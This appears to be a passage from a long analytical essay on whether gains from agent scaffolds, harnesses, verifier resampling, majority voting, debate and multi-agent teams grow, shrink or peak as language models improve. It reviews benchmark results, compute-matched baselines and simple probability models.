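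The team was unsure why the gap was so large and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The second hypothesis would support the view that gains shrink, because the gap would have widened as the old scaffold began to hold models back. Opus 4.5 did score lower than the older Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent, which fits either explanation. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* scored only 33.3% with the leaderboard's Generalist Agent, a still more general scaffold, so removing the test-specific instructions was not enough to close the gap.

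### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

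Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter run cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the Standard run. Across all effort settings, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on games that both setups solved.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained less from similar changes. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25.0 points compared with Astra's 35.9. The difference may not mean that gains grow across generations, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, and Astra's scores come from a separate set that ARC Prize keeps private.

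Results for Astra alone are weak evidence of the opposite trend. The gap between the harnesses narrowed with each higher effort setting, from 80.5 points at low to 35.9 at the maximum. Since the Provider Adapter scores were all close to 100%, the gap narrowed because Astra did better with the Standard harness when it reasoned more. The extra reasoning partly made up for the missing memory. If future models reason better without using more tokens, they may need the preserved reasoning less. But raising a model's effort setting is different from improving the model, and with the Standard harness Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort.

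### Models and harnesses developed together

Both sets of results share a confound. A developer can train a model with the harness it plans to sell and adjust the harness to suit the model. A large benchmark gap may then come from a good match between the two, and a different model might not benefit from the same harness.

OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before acting, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the benchmark's official harness discarded the private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Part of the performance gap therefore comes from removing a kind of memory the model had always had in training.

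The evidence of joint development is weaker for Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the harness to strengths that only Anthropic can study closely, but they say their analysis can't show that this is already happening. They also found that models that ranked higher with CORE-Agent tended to rank lower with Claude Code.

Harnesses built outside the model companies largely avoid this problem. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared two of them, the elaborate OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, across ten models and found that OpenCode's advantage mostly shrank with stronger models on SWE-bench Verified. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that the same comparison found the opposite on more open-ended work in code repositories. This is the result to expect if the argument about harder tasks is right.

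### A model as the supervisor

If better models are better critics, a scaffold that uses a model as its supervisor should improve with every model upgrade. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared such a scaffold with one made of code. They first had AI agents study where a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, went wrong on training tasks. Over three rounds, the agents wrote tools, automatic checks, instructions and notes to prevent those failures.

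Ye and colleagues then used this evolved harness in two ways. In the code version, its tools and checks ran directly around the working model. In the supervised version, the working model had a minimal harness with one command-line tool, and a second copy of the same model reviewed each action before it ran. The supervisor could read guidance adapted from the evolved harness and either approved the action or replaced it. Because both roles used the same model, a gain could not come from a stronger supervisor.

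They tested four models on 100 chemistry problems, in which the model had to identify substances that would react to form a given product. The table lists the weakest model first, with the gain over the minimal harness in brackets.

| Model | Minimal harness | Evolved code | Supervisor with guidance | Supervisor minus code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% | 48% (+32) | 36% (+20) | −12 |
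| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 58% (+25) | 57% (+24) | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 56% (+25) | 60% (+29) | +4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 66% (+16) | 67% (+17) | +1 |

Supervision outperformed code with the two stronger models, by more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the weakest model supervised, it replaced 66% of the actions it reviewed, and the result was 12 points worse than with code.

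The gain from supervision itself rose from 20 points to 24 and then 29, but fell to 17 for the strongest model. The gain from the code harness fell from 32 points to 16, which is consistent with the opposing view. This is possibly in part because the agents designed the harness around the failures of a small model. The results come from single runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

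A supervisor without guidance tests the model as a critic more directly. It changed the scores by −4.0, −0.7, −1.0 and +3.0 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. The trend roughly fits the view that gains grow, but the effects are tiny. Most of the supervisor's value came from the guidance, which the agents had worked out in advance.

Results on other tasks also varied. On spreadsheet work, supervision with guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 76% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 83% to 88%. On tasks in simulated phone and office apps, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% with or without this supervision. Ye and colleagues expect supervisors' advantage over fixed code to grow as models improve, because a supervisor can adapt its guidance to the situation, while code keeps the assumptions of the people or agents who wrote it.

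Some harnesses need a capable model. When Ye and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B in Claude Code, its average score across the three kinds of task fell from 23.3% to 15.9%. They attribute the drop to the model's trouble with large sets of tools and long inputs, and to the lack of specialised tools these tasks needed. A developer who tested Claude Code only with this model would conclude that the harness makes performance worse.

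The same work also shows how a gain can disappear. Ye and colleagues trained the small model on records of supervised work, then removed the supervisor and replaced the evolved harness with a minimal one. The trained model averaged 44.3%, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model with the evolved harness, so training had moved much of the harness's benefit into the model. Training worked less well in chemistry, where the trained model scored 30% and the untrained model with the evolved harness scored 38%. In chemistry, the harness supplied knowledge of reactions and software for checking molecules, which were harder to teach than working habits such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. Ye and colleagues conclude that training reduces what a harness has to provide but does not remove the need for one.

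### Why scaffolds might stay important

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter as much in the future as they do now, or more. They call this a personal view and say they lack the data over time to test it. They do find that scaffolds matter a great deal today. Once they accounted for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so such a switch saves about as much as two years of progress.

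They give most of their reasons for expecting more in a discussion of whether large AI companies will become more dominant. They think scaffolds probably work best alongside heavy spending on computation, which would help expensive models more than cheap ones. They also expect companies to use more computation to design scaffolds, and scaffolds to combine more models on longer tasks. Finally, they expect companies to gain from developing models and scaffolds together. All three would increase the gain from the best scaffolds, although the third would do so mainly for companies that make both models and scaffolds.

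They also give reasons for doubt. Engineers may soon find the best designs, which would leave little room for improvement. The specialised scaffolds in their data may fit the benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. And future models might build whatever tools they need.

GPT-6 Astra already does some of this. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. The harness still had to provide a safe place to run the code, but the model built the parts specific to the game. Whether this counts for or against scaffolds depends partly on how they are defined, since the model still benefits from having tools but relies less on engineers to write them.

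### Ten thousand agents or a single prompt

Two of OpenAI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 seem to support different conclusions about whether these gains persist. In September, it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), which is about 100 years of agent time if all of them ran the whole time. A computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

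In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So a model with little visible scaffolding solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems.

The Navier–Stokes result shows that a very large team of agents can solve an extremely difficult problem. OpenAI reported no attempt by a single agent with the same model and comparable computation, so the result does not show that the team was necessary. The source of the approach is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

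The October papers show how much a strong model can do without a large team of agents, but they don't show that a team would add nothing. A team might have solved many of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no reported progress. A single prompt can also start a long run in which the model uses tools or makes many attempts. To measure what a team adds, OpenAI would have to give the same problems to one agent and to a team, using the same model and total computation.

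## The view that gains rise and then fall

The other two views may each be right about a different range of ability. A scaffold can only choose among, check or rework what the model produces. Voting among 40 samples can't find a right answer if the model never produces one, and there is nothing to fix if the model is always right. The gain is zero at both extremes, so any scaffold that helps must help most somewhere in between. On this view, studies find growing gains when they test models below the level of ability where gains peak, and shrinking gains when they test models above it.

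### Resampling with a verifier

The generate-and-check scaffold allows an exact calculation. Suppose a solver is right with probability p. Its verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the false positive rate. Of everything the solver writes, a share p × t is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × f is wrong and accepted. If the scaffold resamples until the verifier accepts something, the odds that the final answer is right are

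p × t / ((1 − p) × f) = p / (1 − p) × L, where L = t / f.

So the verifier multiplies the solver's odds by L. This is Lu and colleagues' verifier gain, rewritten in odds. The verifier in the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its L is 3.

| Solver alone | With verifier (L = 3) | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2% |
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 17% |
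| 37% | 63% | 27 | 42% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 64% |

The final accuracy is Lp / (1 + (L − 1)p), where p is the solver's accuracy. The gain peaks at p = 1 / (1 + √L), which is about 37% when L is 3. Better verifiers move the peak towards weaker solvers. When L is 9, the peak is a gain of 50 points at p = 25%. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers and the scaffold can try forever, the gain only falls as the solver improves, because even a very weak solver eventually finds a right answer. With a limit on attempts, the gain rises before it falls. With ten attempts and a perfect verifier, it peaks at a solver accuracy of about 23%.

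L would have to rise faster and faster for the gain in points to keep growing past the peak. A verifier with L = 3 adds 25 points to a solver at 50%. Adding 25 points requires an L of 3.8 at 60% and 8.1 at 70%. At 75% and above, no finite L is enough.

The last column of the table shows that, with L fixed, the share of errors removed keeps rising as the solver improves. For this scaffold, then, the gain falls only when measured in percentage points. But L may not stay fixed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to detect, which lowers L. If L fell from 3 to 1.5 while the solver's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the share of errors removed would drop from 50% to 31%.

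The formula also treats every problem as equally hard for the solver. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50%, but resampling would not improve it. Real models fall between these cases, so the formula tends to overstate the gain.

### Debate among copies

A verifier with L above 1 helps at any accuracy between 0 and 100%. Debate can do harm, because an agent that was right may change its mind. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out when this happens. Suppose one round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. If the agents' accuracy is p, the round changes it by

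(1 − p) × a − p × b,

which is positive only while p is below a / (a + b). With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the limit is 80%. At 60% accuracy, a round corrects 8 agents in 100 and misleads 3, a gain of 5 points. At 90% it corrects 2 and misleads 4.5, a loss of 2.5 points. Further rounds bring the accuracy closer to 80% from either side.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit for a single model that keeps revising its own answer. They measured a and b in one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds on eight models and eight datasets. When they artificially changed the accuracy of the first answers, the final accuracy still settled at the same value, so the limit depends on how well the model revises.

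Equivalently, a / b must exceed the odds p / (1 − p). At 90% accuracy, the discussion must be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, and at 99%, more than 99 times. So a better model keeps gaining from debate only if it becomes much harder to talk out of a right answer. A verifier that screens each change of mind can help, since it multiplies a / b by L. The verifier from the earlier example raises the ratio from 4 to 12 and the limit from 80% to 92%.

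With constant rates, though, the gain is largest for the weakest model and falls linearly as accuracy rises. The gain rises first only under a further assumption, such as that agents can adopt a right answer only if another agent already has it. If the chance of correction is proportional to p, the share of agents who are right, and the chance of being misled is proportional to the share who are wrong, the change per round is proportional to p × (1 − p). If right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, the gain peaks when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p nears 0% or 100%. If both are equally persuasive, discussion doesn't change the average accuracy.

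It is hard to tell from transcripts which of these is true. If agents ignored each other and drew fresh answers, some would still switch from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the estimated limit would then equal the agents' average accuracy, and it would look as if they had reached it through discussion. A fair test needs a control group of agents that answer again without talking. An a / b ratio of about 0.82 would produce Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose that ratio to fit the threshold, and nobody has measured it in Kim and colleagues' systems.

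### Voting from 2022 to 2025

When a question has two possible answers, majority voting over a model's answers helps if the model is right more than half of the time on that question and hurts if it is right less often. Voting over five independent answers raises accuracy from 70% to 84% and from 90% to 99%, but lowers it from 30% to 16%. With many possible answers, the right answer only has to be the most common one, so voting can help a model that is usually wrong.

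Wang and colleagues tested five models in 2022, enough to show the gains rising and then falling. The table gives each model's accuracy with a single answer and, in brackets, the percentage points gained by taking the most common of 40 answers. UL2 is a Google model with 20 billion parameters, and the two GPT-3 models are versions that OpenAI trained on code. The coin task asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips.

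| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1% (+3.2) | 10.7% (+4.3) | 50.4% (+0.1) |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% (+8.8) | 59.5% (+23.2) | 71.4% (+4.5) |
| LaMDA | 17.1% (+10.6) | 51.8% (+23.9) | 72.4% (+1.1) |
| PaLM | 56.5% (+17.9) | 94.7% (+4.6) | 88.2% (+3.0) |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% (+17.9) | 96.2% (+3.8) | 99.0% (+0.5) |

On GSM8K the gains from voting only grew, and Wang and colleagues concluded that voting helps larger models more. But on the easier MultiArith problems, the gains had already risen and fallen. On the coin task, which has two possible answers, UL2 was guessing and gained almost nothing, as the theory predicts. When asked to join the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with and without voting.

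The size of the gains fits the theory less well. If LaMDA's 72.4% accuracy on coin-flip questions meant it had a 72.4% chance of getting each one right, a majority vote over 40 answers would have raised its accuracy close to 100%, but it rose only to 73.5%. The model must have been reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others, so the majority answer was mostly the same as its single answer.

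By 2025, some of the benchmarks used to show the benefits of voting had become easy. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested the method on two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, Flash-Lite and the stronger Pro, using a further model call to pick the most consistent answer. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, 20 samples raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, Pro's accuracy rose from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and to 99.6% with 15, a gain of 1.6 points for about 15 times the tokens.

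Loo calls the technique increasingly wasteful, which seems right on these benchmarks. Still, raising accuracy from 98% to 99.6% removes four fifths of the errors, a larger share than voting removed for PaLM on GSM8K. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes this to noise from the extra samples, but such a small dip could easily be chance. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks may be too easy for these models and that voting may still help on harder problems.

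### Mid-tier models and harnesses

The most direct evidence that gains peak for models of middling ability comes from work on harnesses. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent attempt a batch of tasks, had a second model study the records and revise the harness, and then gave the agent the next batch. The revisions mostly consisted of "skills", written procedures that the agent can load when needed, though on one benchmark they also covered prompts and memories. The table shows pass rates with the starting harness and with the revised one, using the best of three revising models, with the points gained in brackets. MCP-Atlas tests tool use on real servers, and SkillsBench covers tasks from many fields.

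| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% (+4.4) | 3.6% → 4.6% (+1.0) | 0.0% → 5.8% (+5.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% (+19.3) | 25.0% → 29.3% (+4.3) | 4.7% → 5.8% (+1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% (+15.8) | 28.0% → 35.0% (+7.0) | 0.0% → 7.0% (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% (+2.4) | 42.4% → 46.0% (+3.6) | 5.8% → 20.9% (+15.1) |
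| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% (+2.8) | 54.0% → 57.2% (+3.2) | 24.4% → 27.9% (+3.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% (+2.6) | 61.0% → 64.6% (+3.6) | 25.6% → 31.4% (+5.8) |

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software issues, the mid-range models gained several times as much as the weakest and strongest ones. On MCP-Atlas, the largest gain was smaller and came from a different model. The SkillsBench results are too uneven to show a clear curve.

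Weak models often failed to use the skills they were given. On SkillsBench, Opus loaded at least one skill in 96% of its runs and Qwen3-32B in 25%. In one run, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request for it inside a larger action, so the skill never loaded. When Qwen3-32B did load a skill, it followed the guidance only 14% of the time, according to a judge model, compared with 76% for Opus. Its adherence also fell during the work, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end on a scale from 0 to 1, while Opus went from 0.89 to 0.80. In another case, Qwen3-32B treated a procedure as a finished script and gave up when the first attempt failed, although the skill listed alternatives.

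Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling effect, but that is probably only part of the reason. Opus still had room to improve, since it failed on a quarter of the software issues and three quarters of SkillsBench. On SWE-bench Verified, the revised harness multiplied Qwen3-235B's odds of success by 2.6 and Opus's by only 1.15. With voting on MultiArith, the odds ratio kept growing while the gain in percentage points fell. Strong models may already know most of what the skills spell out, although the experiment didn't test that.

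Anthropic also made the three strongest models but none of the three weaker ones, so the fall could reflect the change of model family. No model started between 26% and 66% on SWE-bench Verified, so the fall could also begin anywhere in that range. *Self-Harness* (2026), which also revised harnesses while keeping the model fixed, found improvements in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. Its largest gain in percentage points, from 44.4% to 85.0% for GLM-5, started in that range.

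Better models didn't write noticeably better harnesses, either. Lin and colleagues tried seven models as the reviser, and the best and worst differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the best reviser on SkillsBench. This weakens the argument that gains will grow because better models will build better scaffolds.

### Harder tasks

On any fixed benchmark, the points a scaffold adds must shrink as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even if the scaffold works better every year. The fall in gains may therefore be due more to the benchmark than to the scaffold. On harder tasks the model's accuracy is lower, so the gain can rise again. With L = 3, the gain rises from 6 points to 27 when a solver moves from problems it gets right 90% of the time to problems it gets right 37% of the time.

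Starace's results on GAIA fit this view. Starace had preregistered the prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, and the data contradicted it. The gap between scaffolds nearly vanished for Claude Opus on the easier questions but remained large on the harder ones. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, because on those harder questions the choice of scaffold moved Opus's score by 28 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 17 and GPT-5.5's by 6, though all three were their companies' leading models.

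On some tasks, the gains show no sign of falling yet. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compared how well 28 models generated scientific ideas with and without tools. The gain from tools rose with the models' ability (a correlation of 0.69). With tools, the weakest quarter of models scored 0.18 lower on the benchmark's scale, and the strongest quarter scored 0.76 higher. The pattern held when the researchers changed the judge or excluded models' grades of their own work.

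The third view is testable only if its supporters predict where the peak is before they see the results. Otherwise they can explain any rising trend, including this one, by saying that even the best models haven't reached the peak, and any falling trend by saying that the models have passed it. The verifier formula makes such a prediction possible, because anyone can measure L on a sample of answers and calculate where the gain should be largest. Nobody has an equivalent formula for tools or harnesses.

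Harder tasks may not restore the whole gain, because L can change along with the solver's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognise a smaller share of right answers on harder problems, while their ability to spot wrong ones shows no clear trend. If a verifier's acceptance rate fell from 90% to 60% for right answers and stayed at 30% for wrong ones, L would drop from 3 to 2, and the largest possible gain would drop from 27 percentage points to 17.

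## Whether the gain comes from organisation or from extra computation

When a team of agents beats a single agent, the gain may come from teamwork or from extra computation. Many studies can't separate the two effects because they compare the team with one answer from one agent. A debate among five copies of a model over three rounds takes 15 model calls, while the single agent's answer takes one.

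Counting calls still understates the difference, because debaters also read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt, and each agent rereads only the previous round. If the prompt and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5, and the debate with five agents and three rounds costs as much as 35 independent answers. On the same assumption, the debates that Du and colleagues ran, with three copies and two rounds, cost as much as nine answers. They compared them with a vote among three.

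### What the baseline matches

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's method for sorting such comparisons, called PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), distinguishes four kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | What it matches | What a team's win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model and the task | The whole package helps, for whatever reason |
| Several independent answers and a vote | Roughly the number of attempts | Communication may help, unless the team also used more tokens |
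| Equal budget | One stated resource, such as thinking tokens | The team made better use of that resource |
| Full cost curve | The simpler method at many levels of spending | How much the team adds at a given cost |

PACE tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or verifiers. No comparison can match all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results.

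The baseline doesn't have to use exactly as much computation as the team. If a baseline that used less does as well as the team, the team's organisation gave it no advantage over that baseline. If the team does better, researchers can credit its organisation only when the baseline used at least as much computation. Otherwise, the gain could have come from the team's extra computation.

### One run, a vote and a debate

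PACE's worked example uses data from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks. Averaged over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and two rounds of debate among five agents 71.5%. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single run but about 3 points lower than the vote. The vote also used strictly less computation, because it took the answers that the debaters had written before they read each other's work.

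Debate's average loss to voting comes entirely from arithmetic and grade-school maths. On the other five benchmarks, which include medicine, formal logic and common sense, the two are level on average. Debate scored higher in six of the 14 pairs, but PACE leaves these undecided because voting used less computation.

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model of how agents update their answers. Each agent assigns weights to the possible answers and picks one with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five give the right answer, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the chance is still 60%. The chance can rise or fall in a particular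 debate, but its average across debates stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. By contrast, a majority vote among five independent agents with the same 60% chance is right 68% of the time.

The result depends on the assumption, discussed earlier, that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. This fits the experiments, where the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds of debate rose from 70.8% to 82.9% on average. In practice there is no answer key. With a realistic substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, accuracy was 76.3% after two rounds, just below the 76.9% from voting alone.

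### The audit of nine studies

In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied PACE to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. The multi-agent system did no better in 74% of 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, and it scored 4.2 points lower on average. Many of the differences are within noise. By one estimate of that noise, the multi-agent system was clearly ahead in 35 comparisons and clearly behind in 171.

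Changing the baseline explains only part of this. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline. The advantage disappeared against the sampled baseline in 53 of them, but only 15 of those 53 advantages had been larger than noise. Across the audit, multi-agent systems averaged 3.2 points below even a single answer, so many of the designs made results worse. They were only 1.2 points behind baselines with an equal budget.

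Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts six of the nine studies as sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, chose the nine without a systematic search, and took 180 of the 516 configurations from one of them. The 74% figure therefore can't be read as a rate for the whole field. Results also depend on who runs the test. One method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in its makers' paper and 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

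*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents designed by six automated programs with a vote among five answers. The teams cost up to ten times as much and mostly did no better. In one framework, the agents agreed unanimously from the start in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss. Another framework searches for the best arrangement of agents, but half of the 14 arrangements it settled on ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which amounts to voting.

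The exception was a set of very hard maths problems, on which teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than the vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a complex team helps only if its model is already capable, which would support the view that gains grow as models improve. But the teams used much more computation than the vote on these problems too, which could also explain the gain.

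### Equal budgets and cost curves

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens for questions that required several facts in sequence. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks for three of their five team designs. In the chain, a planner splits the question into steps for successive agents. In the ensemble, agents answer separately and a judge model picks one answer.

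| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models could barely reason. Most of the teams' lead at that budget comes from the Gemini models, whose interface does not control thinking tokens exactly. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent led on average, but at 10,000 debate and the ensemble did almost as well, and only the chain stayed well behind. Agents did not have to use their whole budget. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent used only about half as many thinking tokens as the chain.

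Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a single agent should have the advantage. Agents in a team write their messages from the material they have read, and a message can't contain more information about the answer than that material does. A perfect reader of the full material would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages. Real models are not perfect readers, so a team could still do better when a single agent loses track of a long or confusing text.

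To test this, Tran and Kiela gave a Qwen3 model text in which some of the words had been replaced with random ones. The single agent did better than the chain when 30% of the words were replaced, but clearly worse when 70% were. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent did better throughout. Splitting the work seems to help when the text is badly corrupted, a narrower condition than the text being long or cluttered.

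They also ran several versions of Gemini with no limit on thinking. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, both the single agent and the chain improved with each more capable model, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. On these questions, using a better model did not change whether the chain helped.

The best evidence for teams comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which compares 34 configurations of voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents across a range of compute budgets. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer separately, a further layer of copies reads all the answers and writes new ones, and a final copy combines the last set. On 1,000 questions from many subjects, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% with a single answer. With up to about 20 times as much compute, the best vote reached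 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving as compute increased.

These leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are smaller than the margin of error of about 3 points on each score. Wunderlich and colleagues rely on the pattern being consistent across settings and on a second benchmark. They tested only models not trained in long reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, on 250 questions from the same benchmark, had the opposite result. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 1.5 points below voting at the same token count, a difference within noise. A shallower mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting, a difference larger than noise.

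Either way, the choice of model mattered much more than how it was configured. None of Wunderlich and colleagues' configurations of the 8B model reached 53%, although the largest used more computation than a single answer from the 70B model. Averaged over all the methods that used 15 to 20 times the computation of one answer, the extra computation added 2.2 percentage points on questions the model usually got right, 8.5 on those it sometimes got right and 9.0 on those it rarely got right. However, it removed 39% of the errors on the questions the model usually got right, but only 18% and 10% on the other two groups, respectively.

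### When communication can pay

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents could add something that independent attempts cannot if the agents hold different information, if an outside verifier filters their changes, or if they run on models that make different mistakes. When every agent reads the same prompt, messages between them cannot add new information about the answer, though they may still help a model use the information it has.

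Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on puzzles where the information was split among five agents. Each agent saw evidence that favoured a wrong option, plus part of the evidence that favoured the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used nearly as many tokens. Both did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have scored 25%, and a sham debate with messages from unrelated puzzles, which scored 24.8%. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of puzzles. One agent that received all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the tokens. The model was small, and stronger ones may share more, but a developer who can give all the information to one agent should probably do that first.

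Deliberately dividing information among agents sometimes helps. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote problems in which a model had to search tables of share prices and work out when each investor would have reached a profit target. They then designed a team by hand in which one agent parsed the problem, others fetched each investor's prices, and others did the sums on those short extracts. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a vote among five answers and 96.5% with this team, at a similar cost. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 26.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o did not benefit because it kept making mistakes in the retrieval and the sums.

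Extra computation can't explain the result for GPT-5, and the gain was largest for the strongest model. But part of the gain may come from ordinary code, because a Python program directed the agents and made the final comparison between investors, and the voting agents had no such program.

A comparison is also unfair if only one method has a verifier. A test suite that screens the changes in a debate could equally filter independent attempts, so a fair comparison would use it for both.

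Mixing different models can make a vote more reliable because they may share fewer mistakes. If the errors of five agents have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.7 independent agents. At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is 2.8. The models don't need to communicate for this to help, since a scaffold can count their votes. But the benefit can be small. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama and Qwen models, the correlation fell by 0.175 but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points.

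### The 45% threshold with simulated customers

Kim and colleagues' threshold came from tasks that agents carry out without a user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested it on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A model played the customer, and the agent had to follow a written company policy. The score depended mainly on whether the database or the customer's phone ended up in the right state. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that used the tools and an adviser on policy. In each conversation, the team could write about four times as many tokens as a single agent had used in a fairly long conversation.

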